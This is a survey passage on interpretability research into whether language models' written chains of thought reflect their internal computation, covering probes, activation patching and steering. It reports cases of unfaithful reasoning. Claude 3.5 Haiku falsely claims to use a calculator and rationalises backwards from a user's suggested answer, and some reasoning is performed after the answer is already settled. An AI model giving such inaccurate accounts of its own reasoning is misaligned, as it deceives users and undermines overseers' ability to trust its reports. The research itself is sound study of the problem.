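Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. They searched a perceptron layer for a direction that represents which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

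By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream, the hidden state itself, still reversed the model's average preference after Makelov and colleagues made the same kind of removal. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, which gives some reason to trust the lens-based swaps described earlier.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and showed that the removal test also flags a correct direction. They applied the test to h₃, the direction that carries the number in the small network. Part of h₃ also has no effect on the output, and patching only the rest gave 1.8 instead of 5.

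Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2's perceptron layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had preferred to measure changes in the names' relative scores, because several components may each contribute part of a signal. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction may simply insert the answer.

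The reply shows that the removal test cannot determine which directions a model uses, but the original problem remains. In the small network, two different patches give the same output, so the output alone is not enough to tell which one follows the normal route. Comparing a patch with a replacement of the whole component would have revealed the suspicious case in GPT-2, but not the one in the small network, where replacing the whole component also gives 5.

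### Patches that can fit any model

The risk grows when researchers use a computer to search for the part of a hidden state to exchange. An alignment map, φ, translates the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent an intermediate variable. Researchers exchange those coordinates between two runs, translate the result back into a hidden state, and measure how often the model gives the answer that their proposed algorithm predicts. If φ is linear, this is the same as exchanging the hidden state's components along certain directions.

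*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on φ, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough map can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the model, by identifying both inputs, working out what the algorithm would answer and constructing a state that makes the network give that answer.

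They also found such maps in practice for models that could not do the task. On the same kind of sentences with two names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

Barez and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation must be a correct causal abstraction of the computation. Without a limit on the maps allowed between an explanation and hidden states, almost any explanation could pass this test. But if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss values that a model stores in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the limit. They add that their proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a perfect map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so tests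 on new kinds of questions are still informative.

### When the test changes the mechanism

An intervention may also change how the model reaches its answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added three-digit numbers in a chain of thought. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546.

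They prepared 256 such chains in a standard format and changed one digit in the input to a step, such as 511 to 611 in the second addition. If the model relies on the written number, it should continue with 641. On average across the tested steps, it gave the result implied by the changed number in only 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the changed number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

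These results may overstate how often the model ignores its written steps, because it could often detect the change and may then have stopped relying on a number that it would normally have used. Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after a change and checked 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44, gave the right answer without acknowledging the error in eight, added unnecessary steps that led back to the right answer in six, and carried the error through to the end in two.

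To test this, they controlled the model's attention, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the altered chains. For the second addition, the results were:

| Attention during the altered run | Result implied by the changed number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from chains with similar changes | 14.7% |
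| Copied from unaltered chains | 73.3% |

The second condition shows that imposing a recorded pattern makes the model follow the changed number only if the pattern comes from undisturbed runs. When the researchers changed the number's hidden state at a single layer instead of editing the text, the model mostly followed changes at layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept its original result for changes at earlier or later layers. They suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and that the model then draws on other information.

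An ordinary test of this step would therefore have underestimated how much the model normally relies on it. But 73.3% is also an imperfect measure of normal reliance, because forcing attention patterns is another intervention and may block routes that the model normally uses alongside the written step. The effect was also weaker for most other steps. The study is good evidence that a model can switch routes in response to a test, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other tasks.

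The same problem could affect patches of values that don't appear in the text. If researchers replace the internal value France with China in the Lyon question, the prompt still contains "Lyon", and the model may use it to recover France. An unchanged answer would then show that the model can answer without the altered value, but not that it normally does.

### What probe and patch results support

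If patching part of a model's internal state redirects its answer, that part is sufficient to change the answer, but the model may not need it. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested whether it does with a second intervention. They studied models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, including one trained with the CODI method. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls in total. In another problem, 11 red balls remain. If the patch transfers that red count to the first problem, the answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19.

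In the CODI model, such transfers worked almost every time when they copied the stored attention values from the reasoning steps, which later tokens can read. Copying only the current hidden state had a much weaker effect, so a researcher who patched just that state could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the intermediate result. When Ding and colleagues replaced the same stored values with those from a random problem, the original answer remained the preferred one in only 21% of cases, so these values were also necessary. A second model passed the transfer test but did not clearly pass the replacement test.

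They gave no verdict when a model could not do the task reliably without intervention. Merin similarly treats a failed clamp as unscorable if replacing the entire state at the same place also has no effect, unless the purpose is to confirm that the place is unused. With these precautions, the results support the following conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
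| A probe finds the value | The state contains information from which the value can be predicted | The probe calculated the value from copied inputs, or the model does not use it |
| A probe does not find the value | This probe could not recover it from this state | The trace is too small, or the value is stored in another form or place |
| A patch changes the answer as predicted | The altered information is sufficient to redirect the answer | The patch transferred a copied input or the finished answer, or activated an unusual route |
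| A patch has no effect | The model can keep its answer despite this change | The patch missed part of the value, or the model switched to another route |

A successful probe is not enough to confirm that the model used the country in the sentence "Lyon is in France". A copy-controlled patch that works on new cities is much better evidence. If a patch fails, researchers would need to show two more things before calling the sentence unfaithful: that the same patch can detect a country the model does use, at a similar distance and strength, and that the model did not recover the original country from the prompt.

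## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model may write out its reasoning and then give the same answer it would have given without it. To test for this, researchers look for the final answer in the model's hidden states before or during the chain of thought.

Such experiments can support three different claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was predictable | The hidden state before the chain contains enough information to predict the answer | Train a probe on that state |
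| The chain had no effect | The model would have given the same answer without the chain | Remove the chain or cut it short |
| The answer was fixed | The model would have kept its answer even if the chain had pointed to another one | Replace the chain with one that implies a different answer |

A probe may predict the answer from features of the question before the model has worked it out. Even if a chain of thought had no effect on the answer, one that argued for a different answer might have changed it, so the answer was not necessarily fixed.

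### A probe at the last token before the chain

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) ran all three tests on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

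Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state x at the colon, before the model had written anything. For each task, they took 500 training questions and averaged the states separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is the probe's direction:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The probe then scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points in this direction:

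score = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, the ranges cover the five models, and the gain in accuracy is the average across them.

| Task | AUC before the chain | Gain in accuracy from a chain | Answers that changed without the chain | Answers that changed with a wrong chain |
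|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1 point | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social norms | 0.993 to 0.998 | None | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9 points | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 10 points | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

The probe predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On anachronisms, the probe was almost perfect, and replacing the chain with "..." seldom changed the answer. But the answers were not fixed, since every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases when GPT-5 edited the chain to imply the opposite answer.

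The chain raised accuracy on the sports questions by nine points on average, so a chain can matter even when the answer is largely predictable. A low probe AUC also doesn't show that the model needed the chain. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, the AUC was only 0.690, but removing the chain changed none of the 50 answers tested.

### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state at every token that the model generated:

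x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random vectors did, especially in the larger models.

The ICML 2026 website lists *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso. Its abstract reports that steering changed over 50% of answers. The paper has the same authors and probe design and a nearly identical abstract, so it is evidently the same study under another title rather than a replication.

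On yes-or-no questions, a rate of 50% is weak evidence by itself. A model that can no longer reason and only guesses would change about half of its answers, and strong random steering had roughly this effect. The advantage of w over the random directions suggests that w carries information relevant to the answer.

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini classify chains in which steering had led to a wrong answer. In some, the steered model invented a fact to support the wrong answer. In a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, for example, it wrote that he was a basketball player. In others, it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that did not follow. In one, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then concluded that they were not. In a random sample of 200 classified chains, 47 had invented facts and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 had true premises but a conclusion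 that did not follow, and 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow.

Cox and colleagues argue that when the model invents facts, its reasoning is intact but aimed at an answer it has already chosen, and that when its conclusion is unsupported, it has reached the answer without relying on the chain. But more than half of the sample was incoherent. They also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so the steering may have changed that final word directly. They acknowledge this and suggest steering only while the model writes the chain.

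*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried this with models that made choices about risk while researchers steered them towards emotions such as fear. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering both the reasoning and the answer, so much of the steering's influence seems to have passed through the reasoning.

### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike the five models in their main experiments, was specially trained for long reasoning. The probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had hardly more effect than random directions on any task, including anachronisms. They suspect that models with this training work out more of the answer in the chain, although their steering method may also be unsuitable for such models.

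*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool to handle a request. On both benchmarks, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model wrote its first reasoning token. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning and recovered towards the end.

At the strongest setting, steering changed 11 to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the steering pushed. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of them. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but when steered, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

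This shows that a chain can rationalise a decision researchers have forced on the model. But the steering again continued while the model wrote, so the original decision may not have been final before the chain began. Some decisions may also be predictable simply because the prompt offers no suitable tool.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning, and they made the same decision to refuse or comply on 70 to 97% of prompts. According to the paper, an early decision isn't necessarily a flaw, because some prompts are clear enough to settle at once.

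The timing can also depend on how researchers trained and ran the model. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. In a version they fine-tuned to decide directly, the decision was readable at the prompt. When the original model reasoned first, its decision became readable only during its reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the original model's interruptions, from 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent to 23%.

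Mendi and Bent warn that such probes can look better than they are for two reasons. Silence was right in about 87% of their cases, so a probe that always predicts silence would seem accurate. Also, near the end of a chain of reasoning, a probe may only detect a decision the model has already written.

### Following the answer through the chain

To see when the answer becomes readable, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting it from an unfinished chain. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B:

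- An attention probe used the model's hidden states. It learned which tokens to give more weight and combined their states into one prediction. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
- Forced answering cut the chain short and made the model choose an answer immediately.
- A text-only reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the unfinished chain. It named the answer that the chain had reached, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

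On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the text-only reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model continues to write as if it were undecided although its answer is already readable with high confidence. To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the text-only reader improved:

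performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

For DeepSeek-R1, the measure was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. The reader had to report the chain's conclusion rather than solve the question itself, so it was bound to lag behind the model on questions the model could answer at once. The measure shows how late a chain reveals the answer, but not whether the chain influenced that answer.

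In some chains, the probe's predicted answer clearly changed as the reasoning went on. When DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. Once the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. On a question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, yet the model went through all four options three times.

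Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were also less than half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout. They generally seem to reflect real uncertainty, but they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The answers of smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 were harder to predict at the start of the chain, which suggests that these models depended more on it.

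The type of task made an even clearer difference in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 datasets. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Xu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on such tasks, and their probe stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to 97%. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the answer was partly readable early on. But with Qwen3-32B, these early predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a finished plan.

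Forced answers can also show when a chain stops mattering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains from three reasoning models after each sentence i and measured the model's confidence pᵢ in the answer it then gave. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

In GPT-OSS 20B, the increase at this sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest increase. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the chain in that model, but after only 13 to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. In some chains, the model made confident guesses before the boundary and later abandoned them, so even a confident forced answer may not be final.

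The study left out questions that a model answered correctly without a chain, and it required the chain to raise confidence substantially. It therefore describes chains that did matter and how much of them was superfluous. To test the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains on competition mathematics:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes up to the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
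|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because when Scalena and colleagues changed the earlier numbers, they also removed the rest of the chain, so the model had no chance to correct itself. Changing half of the numbers beyond the boundary still altered 28% of the answers, so the later text could affect the answer, though it usually didn't. They also caution that the later text may have uses that a forced answer does not measure.

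### Whether a readable answer is a decision

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and its chain of thought mentions Marseille before settling on Paris. Just before the model writes "Marseille", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe trained to find the final answer could pick up this information and seem to show that the model has chosen its answer, when the probe is only predicting the next name in the text.

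Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this objection on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes at the token just before a reasoning chain first named a wrong candidate, using only chains that had not yet mentioned the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model would name next, and the other predicted its final answer.

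In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right in 96.6% of cases, where guessing among the wrong candidates would give 23.4%. The probe for the final answer reached 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing among all of them. The difference between the two improvements over guessing is what they call the emission gap:

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.575. Han and colleagues checked whether the final-answer probe could detect a signal by adding a weak trace of the right answer to the hidden states. This raised the probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B to 31.7%, but the model could encode the answer in a form that this check doesn't cover.

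Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length about MMLU questions. They used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* and tested it at tokens where the next option to appear was not the final answer. The probe beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option. It could predict the final answer even before any option had appeared in the reasoning. When the model was going to answer incorrectly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just identifying the right answer.

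The two experiments differed in model, task, tokens and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. An attempt to test these differences separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

Boppana and colleagues' finding that a probe can read the answer early on MMLU holds despite the objection. Han and colleagues confirmed it in another model, using the next option as a control, and forced answering gives similar results without a probe. But neither method shows that the answer was already settled. The objection is also weaker against the probe that Cox and colleagues placed before the chain, because the model is usually not about to name an answer there.

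Scalena and colleagues' boundary doesn't depend on a probe either, and it still describes which answer the model would give if forced to stop. The late rise that Xu and colleagues observed is more ambiguous. The model is about to write its answer once it has counted the last digit, so the probe may detect either the finished calculation or the upcoming word.

### Correct answers behind failed chains

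Hidden states can also contain information that would help a model solve a problem its written chain gets wrong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer arithmetic word problems with a written chain of thought. They then asked each model to answer the same problem immediately, and replaced the hidden state at the last token of this prompt with the state from one token of the chain.

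Llama solved 84.6% of the 1,319 problems with a chain of thought but only 8.7% without one. About 200 of its chains failed, and in all but six of these cases, at least one patch led to the right answer.

As with back-patching, one success among many attempts was enough. The researchers tried every token of the chain at about half of the model's layers, or some 1,600 attempts for a 100-token chain in Llama. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked. So the patched state usually mattered, but disturbance alone could explain some successes. Successful patches were much sparser in failed chains than in correct ones.

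The model could write up to 400 tokens after each patch, which gave it room to solve the problem again. Patches that led Llama to write out full reasoning succeeded in 62.5% of cases, while those that led it to give only a final answer succeeded in 10.8%. States from the first quarter of the chain worked best, even though most of the calculation had not yet been written. Many patches therefore seem to have given the model a useful understanding of the problem, or prompted it to reason step by step, without supplying a finished solution.

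These results do not show that the model had computed the right answer internally but wrote down a different one. A failed chain of thought may still faithfully describe a calculation that went wrong, even if some of the hidden states along the way could have led to a better one.

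## Whether written steps match the steps inside the model

Even when a chain of thought as a whole affects the answer, some of its steps may not contribute to it. Researchers check a single step by looking in the model's hidden states for the value written in that step, or by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. The results range from close agreement between written and internal steps in short arithmetic chains to a case in which a model produced a step by working backwards from the answer its user had suggested.

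### Arithmetic chains that the answer depends on

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models small systems of equations, such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write the chain. For this problem, a model first repeats both equations and adds the result "B = 5". It then repeats the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and ends with "A = 6".

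Eight of the nine models solved almost every problem of this kind. To find out when the value of the intermediate variable, B, becomes readable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable. They counted a value as readable at a token if a probe at one or more layers was more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the question predicted B with at most 50.5% accuracy and A with at most 17.9%. Probe accuracy for B passed the threshold just before the model wrote the 5 in "B = 5", and accuracy for A passed it just before the final 6. The other eight models showed the same order. On problems with three calculations, each value in Qwen2.5-7B also became readable in the equation that states it. When B needed no calculation, as in "A = 1 + B, B = 2", it was readable before the chain in every case.

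A probe that succeeds just before a number appears may only detect the next token, an objection Han and colleagues raised about final answers. The interventions are therefore more important. Kudo and colleagues replaced the hidden states of one equation, four layers at a time, with states from another problem. They kept the text of the chain fixed and checked whether the next number changed to the one from the other problem.

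In Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer depended strongly on the later equations in the chain and very little on the question. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, but hardly at all on the original in the question. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5" and not on "B = 2 + 3", so the model apparently reused the result it had written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

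Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the values as they write and that these chains are faithful, meaning that the answer depends on the chain. They don't address whether the model's state before it writes the chain determines the chain's content. The chain also gives only the result of each step, not how the model adds 2 and 3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 shows that a correct written step can hide an unfamiliar method.

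Even in this study, the text sometimes did not match the hidden states. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the nine models, occasionally wrote a wrong value, often shortly after the probes had found the correct one. In one problem, the model wrote 0 for B when the correct value was 4. Kudo and colleagues suspect that the model represents calculated digits and digits from the question in similar ways and may confuse them, but they did not test this.

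### Why the first version came to a different conclusion

More than a year earlier, the same team had read similar experiments differently. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, concluded that models solve simple sub-problems before the chain begins and leave only the longer calculations for the chain. The best probe accuracies before the chain, again for Qwen2.5-7B, were much higher in that version:

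| Value | 2024 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one calculation | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, which the answer does not require | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The most likely reason is a change in how the researchers divided their data. In the preprint, no two problems were identical, but the same sum could occur in both training and test problems. All values are single digits, so only 110 different sums and differences are possible, and 10,000 training problems would include nearly all of them. A probe could therefore learn to label a hidden state with traces of "2 + 3" as 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. For the 2026 paper, Kudo and colleagues kept all equations from the training problems out of the test problems.

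This also reversed the preprint's conclusion, based on the result for C, that models calculate every variable, whether they need it or not. The later paper suggests that they may skip unnecessary ones.

In the preprint, Kudo and colleagues replaced the hidden states in the question from which B was readable with states from another problem. The final answer always changed to the other problem's answer when the model wrote its own chain, but never changed when they made it follow the original chain. The replaced states therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote. Those states also contained the question's digits, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already added the digits.

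The stricter probes could err in the other direction, because a probe not trained on "2 + 3" may fail to detect the result in a form specific to that sum. Even so, 50.5% is well above guessing. In either version, probe accuracy alone can't show whether the model has B before it starts to write.

### A re-test with direct answers

Merin revisited this question using the tests he had developed to distinguish computed values from copied ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, his standard probe predicted B before the chain of thought with 64% accuracy, somewhat higher than in the original study.

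He then shortened the chain to "B = 5, A = 6", so the model could no longer take the sum from a repeated equation. Replacing the entire hidden state at the end of B's equation in the question now changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that encodes the copied digit had the same effect, but replacing the part that represents B without that digit changed the written B in 2% of pairs. The model was evidently getting a number to add from that token, with little sign that it was getting the finished sum.

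Merin also had the model answer immediately, without a chain. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could still predict B with up to 58% accuracy, where always choosing the most common value gives 20%. To see whether the model carries B forward to the answer, he used pairs of problems like these:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2. Here B is 5 and A is 6.
- A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2. Here B is 4 and A is also 6.

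Five tokens lie between B's equation and the token just before the answer. While the model worked on the first problem, he replaced the hidden states of all five tokens, at every layer, with those from the other problem. If these tokens carry B, the model should calculate 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the hidden states of the digit that differs between the two versions of B's equation, here the 3, raised this to 88 to 90%. The model can therefore respond to such a change, but it does not pass B along these five tokens on its own. The model could also have kept B at the end of B's equation and read it directly from there. Replacing the state at that position gave the predicted answer in 6% of pairs that differed in the first digit of B's equation.

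These results are consistent with the model not working out B in advance and storing it. Replacing the entire hidden state at the last token of the prompt had no effect on the direct answer, which also shows how misleading the probe could have been.

Merin could not tell from pairs with the same answer whether the five tokens carry a finished answer, so he also tested pairs with different answers. The model then gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, below the 10% threshold he had set in advance for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. It is still unclear whether that token carries a weak form of the answer, B together with the other number, or only copies of the inputs.

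It is also unclear whether the model forms B as a separate step when it answers directly. The digits in the question still influence the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so the model might combine all three numbers late, or recall a memorized answer for that combination. When the model writes a chain, the tests cannot show whether it had B before it began. The re-test covers only one of the nine models and one type of problem, with small numbers.

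### A root, a guess and a hint

The same model can write a faithful chain for one problem and an unfaithful one for another that looks much alike. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Problem | In the chain | In the attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The model works out the root | The model computes the square root of 64 |
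| cos(23423) | The model claims to use a calculator | No calculation is visible, and the model seems to guess |
| cos(23423), after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | The model presents 0.8 as the cosine | The model derives 0.8 from the user's answer |

The claim about the calculator is certainly false, since the model had none. It is less certain that the model guessed the number. The graphs are incomplete, so the model might have done a calculation that they don't show. Lindsey and colleagues also mention that it could have used the statistical fact that the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

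In the third problem, the model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the result by hand as 4. In the graph, features for this 4 combined with features for multiplying by 5 and led to a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted "0.8" as the cosine. The written reasoning presents the steps in the opposite order, from the cosine to the final answer.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its main groups of features one at a time, and each time the features that depended on the suppressed group weakened. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Suppressing the feature for "4 divided by 5" made answers with 8 as the first decimal digit less likely.

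They also changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote a chain that ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although its written steps sometimes expressed doubt. This comparison supports the same distinction without requiring access to the model's internals.

A reader who checked only the arithmetic might have missed the problem, because 0.8 is close to the true cosine, which is about 0.755 with the angle in radians.

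Lindsey and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. The problems were somewhat artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor often would not have. The graphs also don't show why the model used the user's hint.

The cosine example also shows a limitation of tests that change a written step and check whether the answer changes. If someone replaced 0.8 in the chain with another number, the model might well multiply the new number by 5 and change its final answer. The test would then count the step as one the model uses, even though the chain misrepresents where the 0.8 came from. Such tests therefore need to be combined with evidence about how the model arrived at the step.

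### Corrupting one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much a model's preference for the correct answer depends on each written step. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and removed everything after it. They then compared the model's preference for the correct answer after this altered chain with its preference after the original chain.

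If m is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, the measure is:

NLDD = 100 × (m_original − m_corrupted) / |m_original|

NLDD stands for "normalized logit difference decay". If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the NLDD is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, the NLDD is −50, which means the model favours the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. Ye and colleagues also divide every margin by a model-specific constant to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the fraction.

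Researchers tested three models on bracket matching, logic problems about invented categories such as "wumpus" and "zumpus", and arithmetic word problems. They trained probes to predict a variable related to each task from the hidden states at the end of each step.

| Task | Variable that the probes predicted | Probe accuracy | NLDD, Llama 3.1 8B | NLDD, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | NLDD, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
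| Brackets | Number of open brackets | 75 to 82% | Below 4 | Below 10 | About 12 |
| Logic | Whether the final answer is true or false | About 92% | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Word problems | Type of calculation | 71 to 82% | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |

The probes were about equally accurate in all three models on the logic problems. But corrupting a step and removing the steps after it greatly weakened DeepSeek-Coder's preference for the correct answer and strengthened Gemma's. A probe's accuracy at reading the answer from a chain's hidden states is therefore weak evidence of how much the model depends on that chain.

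Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the model had already worked out the answer and that the chain distracted it. This is possible, since Gemma solved 99% of these problems. But the corrupted chains were also shorter, and Gemma might do better with less text between the problem and the answer, whether or not that text contains an error. The researchers acknowledge that cutting the chain short makes low scores hard to interpret too, because the earlier steps may have been enough to reach the answer. Corrupting a step and leaving the later ones in place would help to separate these explanations.

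On the bracket task, Ye and colleagues' probes on Gemma predicted the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems. They conclude that Gemma had the relevant information but didn't use it to answer. However, each step of the chain includes this number, as in "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the probe used the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may only have recovered a number already in the text. The result shows that information can be present without leading to a correct answer, but not that Gemma had worked out the number itself.

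The study also reports a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption has the largest average effect, about 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. Steps after that point supposedly contribute little. But on the study's logic problems, corruption had the largest effect at the last step for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps to discount.

### Decorative steps

A step can matter even if the answer stays the same when researchers corrupt that step. Suppose a model solves a problem and then checks the result by a different method. If researchers corrupt the check, the original solution still supports the answer, and if they corrupt the solution, the model may still use the check to correct it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain in a post on the forum LessWrong that researchers who corrupt only one step would wrongly conclude that such a check doesn't matter.

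*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each written reasoning step twice. Let P be the probability that the model gives its original final answer when it has to answer immediately after the step. The researchers change the step or the steps before it by adding small random amounts to the numbers.

N = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step changed)

S = P(earlier steps changed, step intact) − P(earlier steps changed, step changed)

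True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

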